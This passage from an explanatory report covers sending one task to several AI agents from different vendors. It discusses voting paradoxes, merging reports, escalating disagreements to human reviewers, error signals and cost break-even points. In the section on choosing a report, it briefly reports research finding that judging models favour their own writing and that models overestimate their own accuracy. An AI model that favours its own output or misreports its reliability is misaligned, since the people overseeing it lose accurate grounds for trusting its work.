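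Voting on each condition separately can also lead to a decision that every agent opposes. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each would do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet each condition passes by two votes to one. A merged research report could likewise recommend a purchase that none of the agents recommended.

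A client can instead give up completeness and accept only claims with very strong support. According to List and Pettit, voting on k claims always gives a consistent result if each claim needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the voters. For the three claims about the firm, that means more than two thirds, so three agents would have to be unanimous. In the example they aren't unanimous on any claim, so the client would learn only that it has a problem to look into. With ten claims, each would need more than 90% support.

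Giving some agents more weight doesn't solve the problem unless one agent outweighs all the others together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that doesn't require voters to be treated alike. It covers procedures that decide each claim only from the votes on that claim and accept any claim that every voter accepts. For sets of connected claims like these, the only such procedures that always give a complete and consistent result are those that copy one particular voter.

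Another approach from computer science compares whole sets of claims. The client lists every consistent combination of answers and picks the one that differs from the reports on the fewest claims in total. In the example, report A's answers differ from B's on two claims and from C's on two, for a total of four. B's and C's answers also have totals of four, and a combination that rejects both conditions has a total of five. The method therefore rules out only that last combination and leaves the three reports tied. Ties would be less common with more agents or more claims.

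In a free-form report, most of the links between claims go unstated, so a contradiction introduced by voting is hard to notice. It therefore helps if the client decides before the work starts which claims a recommendation depends on, and gives every agent the same decision rule.

### Choosing one report

A client can avoid such contradictions by keeping one agent's report whole, since its parts at least come from a single line of reasoning. One method is to pick the report most similar to the rest. The client scores how much each pair of reports overlaps, in wording or claims, and chooses the report with the highest total. This requires no reference answer and excludes a report that strays far from the others.

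Choosing the report that most resembles the others favours the most ordinary one, which may leave out the most valuable finding. It can also easily give a misleading result when two of the three vendors sell the same model. Their reports will resemble each other more than either resembles the third, so one of the two will almost always win.

Another method has a model read all the reports and pick the best. The judge can recognise a good report that is unlike the others, but it has its own biases. Research has found that judging models are affected by the order of the answers and tend to favour longer ones. They may also prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, 2024) found that models could often tell their own texts from those of people and other models, and that the better a model was at this, the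 more strongly it preferred its own. A client with reports from a GPT agent and a Claude agent should therefore use a third company's model as the judge, remove the vendors' names and vary the order of the reports. Removing the names may not be enough, because each report keeps its style.

Choosing among reports by each agent's own confidence works badly. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran each of three open models eight times on the same tasks and kept the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions with short answers, this raised the smallest model's score from 27% to 51%. On two benchmarks that require long written answers, the average change across the three models was less than half a point, and the score fell in two of the six model-benchmark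 pairs.

Even perfect selection among the answers may help little. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer 100 research questions, and scored each answer out of 100. Claude did best, with a mean of 70.5. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each question after the scoring gave a mean of 72.4, only 1.9 points higher. To do better than that, a client has to combine the answers.

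### Having a model write a merged report

The least structured method is to have a model read all the reports and write a new one. Standard Council, a system built by Wu and colleagues, does this in two steps so that a person can inspect the notes written in between. The three models first answer the question without seeing one another's answers. Grok 4.6 then receives the answers, labelled A, B and C, and writes notes under seven headings, which cover what the question requires, the claims and which answer each came from, agreements, disagreements, calculations, sources and an outline. A separate call to Grok 4.6 writes the final report from the question and the notes, without seeing the original answers. If a detail is missing from the final report, a reviewer can check the notes to see which step lost it.

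The 100 questions came from DRACO, a benchmark that lists what a good answer to each question should contain, such as a particular fact or comparison. Another model, DeepSeek Flash, scored every answer on each criterion from 0 to 4, with deductions for undesirable content. The models had no web access, so the test measures how well the system combines what the models learned in training, not how it handles conflicting sources.

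| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 64.8 |
| Grok merging the three answers in one step | 69.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.5 |
| Standard Council | 71.0 |
| Best of the three answers, chosen after scoring | 72.4 |

The Council did better than Claude on 49 questions and worse on 49, and the 0.5-point difference in their means could easily be due to chance. Merging would not have measurably helped a client that already knew Claude was the strongest, and it generated about three times as much text as Claude alone. Without that knowledge, a client might have chosen GPT or Gemini, and the Council scored six to eight points higher than either.

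Wu and colleagues report that the two-step method beat merging in one step by 1.9 points, but the gap is probably due to a difference between versions of Grok. The service returned the same version label for all the two-step answers, but a different label for 32 of the 100 one-step answers. On the 68 questions where the labels matched, the one-step method was ahead by 1.7 points. On the other 32, the two-step method's lead must have averaged more than nine points, and it won 29 of them. Wu and colleagues caution that a label doesn't identify the exact model, and that they didn't design the study to isolate the effect of the notes. On this evidence, the notes are useful for checking the work, but there is no good reason to think that they improve it.

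Wu and colleagues also measured what happens to a correct finding that appears in only one answer. They grouped the criteria by how many of the three original answers met them, counting a criterion as met if an answer scored at least 3 out of 4 on it.

| Original answers that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Met by the Council | Met by the one-step merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
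| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Both methods lost about half of the points that only one model had made, although the benchmark's criteria asked for them. Some of that loss may be noise, since a slightly lower score can turn a met criterion into an unmet one. A majority vote on individual points would have lost all 419 of these points. Even if it kept every point made by two or more models, it would have met 2,167 criteria, compared with the Council's 2,305.

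A merged report can also obscure an answer that the originals gave plainly. One question was about insurance for investigative journalism in the Balkans on a budget of 15,000 euros. Gemini's and Claude's answers scored full marks for explaining whether the budget was feasible. The Council's report repeatedly raised doubts about this and scored 1 out of 4, and its total for the question was lower than any of the three answers' totals. The caution may have been justified, because the judge compared the reports with a list of criteria and didn't check the insurance market. But the merged report would have been less help to a client who wanted to know whether the budget was enough.

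The merging model can also add errors. Anything it writes that isn't in the original answers comes from its own knowledge, but a reader may assume that several agents confirmed it. The Council met 21 criteria that none of the three original answers had met, so merging does add new material. Wu and colleagues didn't check facts beyond the criteria, so their study can't show how much of the new material was wrong.

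Grok had written none of the three answers, so it couldn't favour its own. But the answers always appeared in the same order, with GPT's first and Claude's last, so we can't tell from the study whether an answer's position affected how much of it Grok kept. A client can easily avoid this problem by shuffling the reports each time.

### What is lost without the agents' working

A merging model that sees only the finished reports has to guess which of two conflicting claims is better supported. Lee and colleagues tested how much it helps if the model can also see the agents' work. Their system, AggAgent, gives the merging model access to each agent's trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, its searches and the pages it read.

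Eight trajectories are too long for a model to read at once, so AggAgent uses tools to look things up in them. The first tool retrieves the final answers, so the model can see where they agree and differ. The second searches one trajectory for particular words, and the third returns a chosen stretch in full. The model then writes a new answer and submits it with a reason. If two reports disagree about when the firm's patent expires, for example, the model can search both trajectories for "patent" and find that one agent read the patent register and the other read an old news article.

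Lee and colleagues compared AggAgent with merging only the final answers, and with summarising each trajectory and then merging the summaries. The table gives scores out of 100 on ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 open-ended research tasks. Each model did the research eight times and then merged its own results.

| Model | One report | Merging final reports | Merging summaries | AggAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
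| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.5 | 36.8 | 31.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.5 | 42.1 | 37.5 | 49.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 40.3 | 45.4 |

For the smallest model, merging eight finished reports gave a slightly worse result than a single report. Merging summaries was worse than one report for two of the three models, which suggests that compressing the evidence first hurts the result. AggAgent was best for all three models. Across all six benchmarks in the study, it beat merging the final answers by 2.4 to 5.3 points on average and added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs.

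Besides having the extra information, AggAgent works in several steps, while the method that merges final answers makes a single call to the model, and this accounts for some of the advantage. The eight attempts came from one model, so reports from competing vendors might contain more for a merging model to combine, even without the trajectories.

AggAgent did much worse on report-writing tasks, where the good material was spread over several attempts, when Lee and colleagues had it pick one of the eight answers instead of writing a new one. The difference was smaller on search questions, which usually have one right answer, but merging sometimes helped there too. When MiniMax-M2.5 merged GLM-4.7-Flash's attempts, AggAgent scored above the any-correct ceiling on one search benchmark, so it must have put together some correct answers from attempts that were all wrong.

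A client whose vendors hand over only the artifacts can't use AggAgent, which also needs the agents' trajectories. But it may not need the full trajectories. When Lee and colleagues hid the agents' reasoning and kept only the tool calls and their results, the average score fell by 2.8 points for the smallest model, 1.3 for the next and almost nothing for the largest. All three still beat every method that worked without the trajectories. A vendor could therefore provide most of the benefit by sharing a log of searches and pages, without revealing how its agent reasons.

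If vendors won't do that, the client can ask for evidence in the artifact. The client might require a page address, a date and a supporting passage for each important claim, along with a list of what the agent looked for and didn't find. If only one report mentions a lawsuit against the firm, the client could use the lists to tell whether the other agents searched for lawsuits and found none or never searched. But the vendor chooses what to include in the list, and the client can't check it against the record of what the agent actually did.

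### Merging or keeping the originals

Keeping the original reports side by side, as Microsoft does, avoids the main losses of a merged report. Readers still see a finding that only one agent made, along with its conditions, and can tell which vendor's agent made it. Wu and colleagues instructed their writer not to mention the original answers, so a reader of its report couldn't tell a claim made by all three models from a claim made by only one.

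The disadvantage is the amount of reading. Claude's answers in that study averaged about 5,300 words, so three reports of that length would total about 16,000. A busy reader may read the first and skim the others, which wastes the extra reports the client paid for. Readers may also prefer the report that is best written or that confirms what they already thought.

Putting a short comparison before the original reports reduces the reading. The most useful comparison would list claims that several reports support from independent sources, claims on which the reports conflict, and claims that appear in only one report. This last group deserves the most checking, because the merging models in Wu and colleagues' study lost such claims most often, and a model writing a summary may drop them for the same reasons. Readers who have the originals can at least search them for whatever the summary missed.

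When another program will use the result, nobody will read the original reports, and the program needs a single answer in a fixed format. Having every agent fill in a form is safer than extracting the answer from a merged report, because the program can compare the fields directly and stop when they conflict.

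## What does disagreement reveal, and when should it go to a human?

A program that stops when two agents' answers conflict uses disagreement to detect errors. It will miss some errors, because two agents can return the same wrong answer. It will also raise false alarms, because the answer the client would have used may be right and the other one wrong.

### How many errors disagreement catches

Suppose a client gives every task to two agents, accepts the first agent's answer if the two match, and otherwise sends the task to a person. Each agent is right on 80% of tasks and both are wrong on 10%, so each is wrong alone on another 10%. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 87% of the time, as models did in the Colombian law benchmark. The agents then disagree on 21.3% of tasks: the 20% where only one is wrong, and the 1.3% where both are wrong but give different answers.

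The table compares them with two agents that are just as accurate but err independently, so both are wrong on only 4% of tasks.

| | Overlapping errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70% | 64% |
| Exactly one wrong | 20% | 32% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Tasks escalated | 21.3% | 32.5% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 11.1% | 5.2% |
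| First agent's errors caught | 56.5% | 82.6% |
| First agent's right answers escalated | 12.5% | 20% |

When the agents' errors overlap, an agreed answer is still wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent's answer. Sending the 21.3% of tasks on which the agents disagree to a person catches about 56% of the first agent's errors, while reviewing a random 21.3% of tasks would catch only 21.3% of them. If the errors are independent, the agents disagree about 50% more often, and reviewing those disagreements catches 83% of the first agent's errors. A client who sees the disagreement rate fall therefore can't tell whether the agents have improved or have started to make the same mistakes.

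If e is the first agent's error rate, b the share of tasks on which both agents are wrong, and m the chance that two wrong answers match, then

share of the first agent's errors caught = 1 − b × m / e

The 87% figure is probably too high for many tasks. Kim and colleagues found a rate of 60% on the Helm questions. At that rate, escalation would catch 70% of the errors, and 7.9% of agreed answers would be wrong.

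In almost half of the escalated tasks, the first agent was right, so the escalation was a false alarm. The second agent was right equally often, and in 6% of escalated tasks neither was. A reviewer who is asked only to choose between the two answers will get that 6% wrong.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth paying for if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. The client should escalate when

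P(error given the pattern of answers) × loss from an error > cost of review

In the example with overlapping errors, the first agent is wrong on 53% of the tasks where the agents disagree and on 11% of those where they agree. If a review costs 20 euros, the client should review nothing when an error would cost less than 38 euros, only the disagreements when it would cost between 38 and 181 euros, and everything when it would cost more. If the agents erred independently, the upper limit would be 388 euros, so the client could trust agreed answers on tasks with higher stakes.

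The rule depends on the chance of error, and disagreement is only evidence about that chance. When a common cause misleads every agent, as in the earlier three-agent example, it may be better to review the unanimous answers first.

Reviewers also make mistakes, so if a reviewer would get a share h of such tasks wrong, the client should subtract h from the chance of error before multiplying by the loss. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time still removes most of the errors when the agents disagree, but hardly improves on agreed answers that are wrong 11% of the time. Reviewing those agreed answers would pay only if an error cost at least about 1,900 euros.

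DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a version of the rule for a single agent that has to choose between acting and asking a person. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × loss on average, so it should ask whenever p is below

1 − cost of review / loss from an error

If an error costs four times as much as a review, an agent should act without review only when its chance of being right is above 75%. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points would act whenever its true chance was above 65%.

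They then tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and flagging toxic comments, and found that the models had very different thresholds for escalating. Each model was told how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, made its own prediction, and decided whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5 mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5 nano did so when it was 91%. The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's self-estimate from how often it escalated when no accuracy was stated. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. A client therefore shouldn't assume that a request for review means the same thing from different vendors' agents.

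Telling GPT-5 mini the cost ratio and letting it reason more raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. A small model trained to write out the calculation made almost no mistakes when the task stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, but without that figure it decided correctly only about 84% of the time. An ordinary program can do the multiplication, so the hard part for the client is estimating the chance of error. It can do that by checking a sample of its own past tasks for each pattern of answers.

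### How well disagreement predicts errors

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how well a second model's reaction to an answer predicts whether the answer is wrong. Their main signal, cross-model perplexity, doesn't require the second model to answer the question. The second model reads the first model's answer and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), given the question and the tokens before it. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

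perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

If the second model gives every token in the answer a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. Gorbett and Jana give the example of a model that confidently answers 1942 when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. The first model's uncertainty is low, so it doesn't reveal the error, but the answer has high perplexity under a second model that expects 1941.

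The table shows how well several warning signs separated wrong answers from right ones on academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU), trivia questions with and without a source text (TriviaQA), and school math problems (GSM8K). Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Warning sign | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
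|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second model's own answer differs | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Asking the second model if the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |

Comparing the two models' answers worked better than perplexity on all four tests, by a wide margin in mathematics. Perplexity takes much less compute, as the second model only has to read the first model's answer. It also suits opaque agents, because the client needs only the artifact and a model it can run itself. It may be most useful for helping a client with one artifact decide whether to pay for another, since a client that already has two can compare them directly.

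Like any comparison, perplexity fails when the second model makes the same mistakes as the first. On trivia questions that came with a source text, Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally accurate, and Qwen's check of Mistral's answers scored 0.42, worse than guessing. On MMLU, the size of the accuracy gap made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of similar size from different companies. All seven models were small and open, and perplexity can penalise a correct answer for unexpected wording, so these results are weak evidence about long reports from today's strongest agents.

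Disagreement between commercial models also points to difficult cases. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each assign one of 30 labels, such as giving a hint, to 825 remarks by mathematics tutors. Two education experts had already agreed on the right label for each remark. The researchers scored disagreement as 0 when all three models gave the same label, 0.58 when they split two to one, and 1 when all three differed. The majority vote generally became less accurate as the score rose. Part of that decline is unavoidable, because when all three labels differ, at most one can be right, so a random choice among them succeeds at most a third of the time.

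A larger test avoided this problem. The researchers used six vendors' models to find which labels caused the most disagreement on 6,595 remarks, then tested the same models' use of those labels on 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labelled. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels. The models scored 0.30 on the ten most disputed labels, 0.55 on the middle ten and 0.66 on the ten least disputed, so disagreement predicted where they would do badly on new material. But 0.66 is a modest score, so the models also made many mistakes with the labels they disagreed about least.

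### When the models agree with one another but not with people

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to diagnose why the student had made a mistake in each of 100 tutoring extracts from one company. The six labels included a conceptual gap, a slip in carrying out the right method, and "not applicable" for extracts with too little information. Two people who knew the labelling rules well first diagnosed each extract separately, then settled their disagreements without seeing the models' answers.

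The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two people initially agreed on 71 extracts, compared with about 30 expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.59. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models, but 0.52 to 0.60 between individual models and the final human diagnoses. The models' majority vote scored 0.57, no better than the best single model. Running a newer Gemini model at its highest reasoning setting didn't close the gap.

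The models all tended to diagnose a conceptual gap. They marked only 9 or 10 extracts "not applicable", compared with 21 in the human standard. In one extract, the student correctly said that 6 divided by 2 is 3, began the next step and was cut off. The human standard has no diagnosis for this extract because the final answer was missing, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. A client that escalated only disagreements to a human would have missed it.

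Some of the gap between the models and the human standard may reflect legitimate differences in interpretation, since the two people had disagreed on 29 extracts and the models matched the standard about as well as the people had first matched each other. But the models' errors leaned in one direction, which suggests a shared bias. The size of the gap may also differ in ordinary work, because the sample was small and Cohn and colleagues deliberately included many extracts that were hard to classify.

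### Error, ambiguity or judgement

Disagreement doesn't always mean an agent has made a mistake. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers independently classified the same texts using the same instructions. The models disagreed much more often on the texts that the researchers disagreed on.

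Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the 13 models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share that answered yes. It is 0 when all the models give the same answer, 0.14 when one differs, and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, disagreement among the models averaged 0.075 on texts the researchers classified unanimously and 0.250 on texts they disagreed on. The other seven studies showed nearly the same pattern.

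In one study, unclear instructions caused much of the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote them with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people. Agreement between people and most of the recent models also rose, but two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

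A reviewer can often identify why agents disagree by asking what would settle the dispute. If their programs give different lengths for February 1900, a calendar shows that 28 days is correct and 29 is wrong. If the programs round ties differently when calculating a company's bills, adding the rounding rule from its contracts to the task description would settle the matter. If two agents accept the same facts about a firm but disagree on whether its debts make it too risky to buy, they differ in judgement, and the person responsible for the purchase has to decide.

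If the cause of the disagreement isn't obvious, the reviewer can clarify the description and rerun the task. If the agents then agree, that suggests the original description was unclear, though it doesn't show that the client chose the right rule. Rewording the task slightly and repeating it also helps, because Nakamura and colleagues found that most models' answers were less stable on texts that divided people. An agent that changes its answer after a slight rewording probably doesn't have strong grounds for either answer.

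If the disagreement comes from an error, the client can correct that one result, but if the task description is ambiguous, the client should change it, which also prevents the same dispute on later tasks. Some ambiguity may remain, and a client that only needs a total doesn't have to decide every case. If agents sort 1,000 complaints and find 300 serious, 600 minor and 100 that could reasonably be either, the client can report that between 30% and 40% are serious. Nakamura and colleagues propose ranges like this. They use disagreement to estimate which cases are ambiguous and a random sample of human judgements to correct the estimate.

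### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer who sees that two of three agents chose an answer may adopt it. It is safer to show the task and the evidence first, ask for a judgement with a reason, and then reveal the agents' answers. The reviewer should also be able to answer "neither" or "not enough information". For code, the most useful evidence is an input for which the programs produce different outputs.

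He, Zhou and colleagues provide some support for hiding the models' answers at first. They compared several ways for the two experts to help improve the models' instructions. With the original instructions, the models' combined labels were right 53.4% of the time. The best result was 53.7% when the experts edited a model's proposed rewrite, and 60.5% when they answered questions about the disputed labels. Accuracy was highest, at 64.9%, when the experts labelled 120 disputed remarks and explained their choices without seeing the models' labels, and a model then used their reasons to rewrite the instructions. This took each expert about three hours, while the instructions they had written themselves over six months gave 57.8%.

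The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the labels, because the methods also differed in the kind of work and in how many instructions changed. Both experts also tried the methods in the same order, with the best one last, and had already spent months on the project. Still, the results suggest that experts' reasons are worth recording, because they can improve later work as well as settle the current case.

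Having the agents debate until they agree is a poor substitute for a human reviewer. In an early trial, He, Zhou and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o, each imitating one of the experts, label the 825 remarks. On the 110 remarks where the copies differed, a debate between them reached the experts' answer only 21.8% of the time. Using stronger models from different vendors, or calling a third agent only when two disagree, might work better, but neither adds the information missing from an ambiguous task.

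### Checking some unanimous cases

In the example with overlapping errors, 1,000 tasks produce 787 agreed answers, 87 of which are wrong. To learn about these errors, the client also needs to check a random sample of the agreed answers, ideally mixed in with the disputed ones so that the reviewer doesn't know which are which.

Checking a small sample of agreed answers is enough to reveal a high error rate. If 11% of agreed answers are wrong, a check of 50 will find at least one error 99.7% of the time, and five or six on average. But finding no errors in 50 doesn't prove that agreement is safe, because that would still happen 5% of the time if the true error rate were 5.8%. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the client would need about 300 checks without an error. The client can also use the results to estimate the error rate that the escalation rule requires for unanimous answers.

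The client should sample each kind of task separately if it can, because shared errors may be concentrated in one kind. Even a large random sample will usually miss a rare shared fault. The circle mistake in the missile programs affected 419 of a million inputs, so 300 random checks would have only a 12% chance of including an affected input. Finding such a fault takes a deliberate search for unusual cases.

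## What does redundancy cost, and when is it worth paying for?

A client that sends a task to n vendors pays n fees. It also pays for the aggregator, for the time people spend comparing the results, and for any harm that waiting does. The total is

cost = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ + A + H + D

where fᵢ is the fee of vendor i, A is the cost of running the aggregator, H is the cost of the human time and D is the cost of the delay.

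Human time can easily be the largest cost. If three vendors each return a report of 5,300 words, the length of Claude's in Wu and colleagues' test, someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 66 minutes to read all three, compared with 22 for one. At 60 euros an hour, reading the two extra reports costs 44 euros, which may well be more than the vendors charged for them.

If the agents work at the same time, a client that wants every answer waits for the slowest. Suppose each of three agents independently has a 90% chance of finishing within half an hour. All three finish in time only 73% of the time, but at least two do 97% of the time. A client that stops waiting once two results match will therefore seldom wait for one slow agent. This saves time but not necessarily money, because the client can't count on cancelling the third task.

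Giving a task to n agents can cost more or less than n times the price of one, depending on which agent the client would otherwise have used. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and found that asking all twelve cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one, because the other eleven were cheaper on average. But a client that normally uses a 5-euro agent and adds two from other vendors at 10 and 15 euros pays six times as much for three agents.

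The choice of agents can matter more than their number. In *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), 25 models forecast future events at prices per call that differed by a factor of roughly 100. On one benchmark, a committee of three selected models made 12% of the calls of a full vote but cost 21% as much. Prices per call aren't always a good guide to total cost either. In the coding tests of *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a prompt cache, which lowers the price of text the model has already read, worked for an agent on one model but failed on another.

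The aggregator can also use many tokens. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Skurikhin, Taylor and DeBardeleben (2026) built small groups of models in which another model judged the drafts and wrote corrections. Judging and coordination took 45% to 47% of all tokens, more than the extra drafts did.

### The break-even point

The rule for human review also applies to extra copies, which pay when the loss they prevent on average is greater than their cost:

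(e₁ − eₙ) × L > extra cost

Extra agents are worth paying for when the loss from a wrong result, multiplied by the reduction in the error rate, exceeds their cost. Suppose one agent costs 5 euros per task, and using five agents cuts the error rate from 12% to 9%, the improvement that Nogueira and colleagues reported for voting on programs. The four extra agents cost 20 euros, so they are worth using only if a wrong result costs more than 20/0.03, or about 667 euros. If someone whose time costs 40 euros an hour also spends 15 minutes comparing the programs, that adds 10 euros and raises the threshold to 1,000 euros.

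The first extra copies usually help the most. In the same study, three copies had an error rate of 10%. The table shows the fees plus the expected loss for each number of copies, excluding the cost of comparing answers.

| Copies | Fees | Error rate | Total if an error costs 400 | Total if an error costs 800 | Total if an error costs 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 12% | 53 | 101 | 149 |
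| Three | 15 | 10% | 55 | 95 | 135 |
| Five | 25 | 9% | 61 | 97 | 133 |

When an error costs 800 euros, running five copies is better than running one, but running three is better still. The last two copies add 10 euros per task and prevent one error per hundred tasks, so they are worth running only when an error costs more than 1,000 euros. A client that compares five copies only with one would miss that three is the better choice.

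The threshold rises in proportion to the price of the task, so it is best stated as a multiple of that price. Five copies are worth buying here when an error costs at least 133 times as much as one attempt. In *From Small to Large*, the best committee of four models answered 89.4% of questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for the best single model, and cost 3.1 times as much. The committee would be worth its extra cost when an error costs more than 2.1/0.011, or about 191, times the price of one answer. For a medical question that costs a cent to answer, the threshold is only about $1.91. But this committee was the best of the 495 possible groups of four, chosen after their scores were known, so a client choosing beforehand should expect a smaller gain.

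L is the loss that remains after the client's other checks. If a test suite catches a wrong program before anyone uses it, the client loses only some time and the price of another attempt. Redundancy is therefore worth much more for errors that nobody would otherwise notice.

### Calling a third agent only when two disagree

A client that wants a majority of three can start with two agents and call the third only if their answers differ. If the first two agree, they already have a majority, so the third vote couldn't change the result.

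With two possible answers and agents that are independently right 80% of the time, the first two differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the client calls a third agent only when the first two differ, it makes 2.32 calls on average instead of 3 and is still right 89.6% of the time. In the break-even example, agents that are each wrong on 12% of tasks can differ on at most 24% of them, since two right answers always match. The average cost of three-way voting then falls from 15 euros to at most 11.20, and the threshold falls from 500 euros to at most 310.

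The order of the calls also affects the total cost when agents' prices differ. Suppose two agents cost 1 euro each, a third costs 5, and any two disagree 32% of the time. A full vote costs 7 euros. Calling the two cheap agents first, and the expensive one only if they disagree, costs 2 + 0.32 × 5 = 3.60 euros on average. Starting with the expensive agent and a cheap one costs 6.32.

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used decision models to judge whether each of 9,852 responses contained a particular kind of error, such as an invented fact. Decision models choose a label from a fixed list and attach a probability to it instead of writing text. Calling the two cheaper models first, and the third only when they disagreed, gave the same verdicts as a full vote of three at roughly half the cost.

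The drawback of the staged version is time, because the third agent starts only after the first two finish. If every agent takes 20 minutes, a full vote always takes 20 minutes, while the staged version takes 40 in the 32% of cases where the first two disagree.

The same idea works with larger votes. A client that wants a majority of five can stop as soon as three answers match, which takes 3.63 calls on average if the agents are independently right 80% of the time. A better rule is to keep asking until one answer leads by two votes. With the same agents, this is right 94.1% of the time after 2.94 calls on average, compared with 94.2% for a vote of five. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reports that Meyerson and colleagues used a rule of this kind at every step of a million-step puzzle and made no errors. But the rule sets no limit on the number of calls, and a client with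 three vendors soon has to ask one of them twice, which gives weaker evidence.

### Choosing which tasks to duplicate

Suppose an error would cost a client 100 euros on each of 900 tasks and 2,000 euros on each of another 100. With the prices and error rates above, running five copies on every task would cost an extra 20,000 euros and prevent losses of 8,700 euros. Running five copies on only the 100 high-stakes tasks would cost an extra 2,000 euros and prevent losses of 6,000 euros.

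Whether redundancy is worthwhile depends on the task's difficulty as well as its stakes. When three independent, equally accurate agents choose between two answers, a majority vote removes the most errors if each agent is right about 79% of the time. Compared with using one agent, it cuts the error rate by 9.6 percentage points at that accuracy, 1 point at 99%, and 2.5 points at 55%.

Liu and colleagues tested a confidence cascade, in which the most accurate model decides first and passes only its least confident cases to a second model, which can pass some on to a third. The cascade helped most on three kinds of error: false facts, invented facts and claims that the source text didn't support. On these, it was 1.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than its best member and took 1.1 to 1.3 model calls per case. The gain hardly shrank when the researchers chose the settings on one part of the data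 and tested them on another. A majority vote of the same three models was only about a point more accurate than its best member on two kinds of error, and less accurate on the other three.

The cascade hardly helped with responses that contradicted themselves or ignored instructions, where the models' stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Most artifacts from opaque agents don't come with a probability, so a client may have to sort tasks by their stakes or by how often similar tasks have gone wrong.

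### Paying for one agent instead

Before buying more copies, a client should check the price of one better agent. If a stronger agent charged 10 euros and erred 9% of the time, it would be as accurate as five copies of the 5-euro agent and cost 15 euros less, and there would be no answers to compare.

A client who uses only one agent has to know which is better, and finding out can be expensive. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, the best single model scored 0.820 on a forecasting benchmark and cost $0.35, while the three-model committee cost $4.51, almost thirteen times as much. But identifying the best model required known answers, and a practical method of choosing a single model scored 0.790. The committee scored higher than a vote of all 25 models, which scored 0.800.

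A client with many similar tasks can run a trial to identify the best agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that telling its coding agents apart on one model would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. At 5 euros a run, a trial of two vendors costs 390 to 1,130 euros, which would pay for the extra copies on about 20 to 57 tasks in the five-copy design. The result might not last, because the agents' ranking reversed when the underlying model changed.

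Another option is to let one agent think for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups of agents the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning towards an answer. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In the design closest to redundant delegation, several copies of one model answered independently, each with a share of the tokens, and a judge chose one answer. The table shows average accuracy.

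| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Independent copies and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 33.3% |
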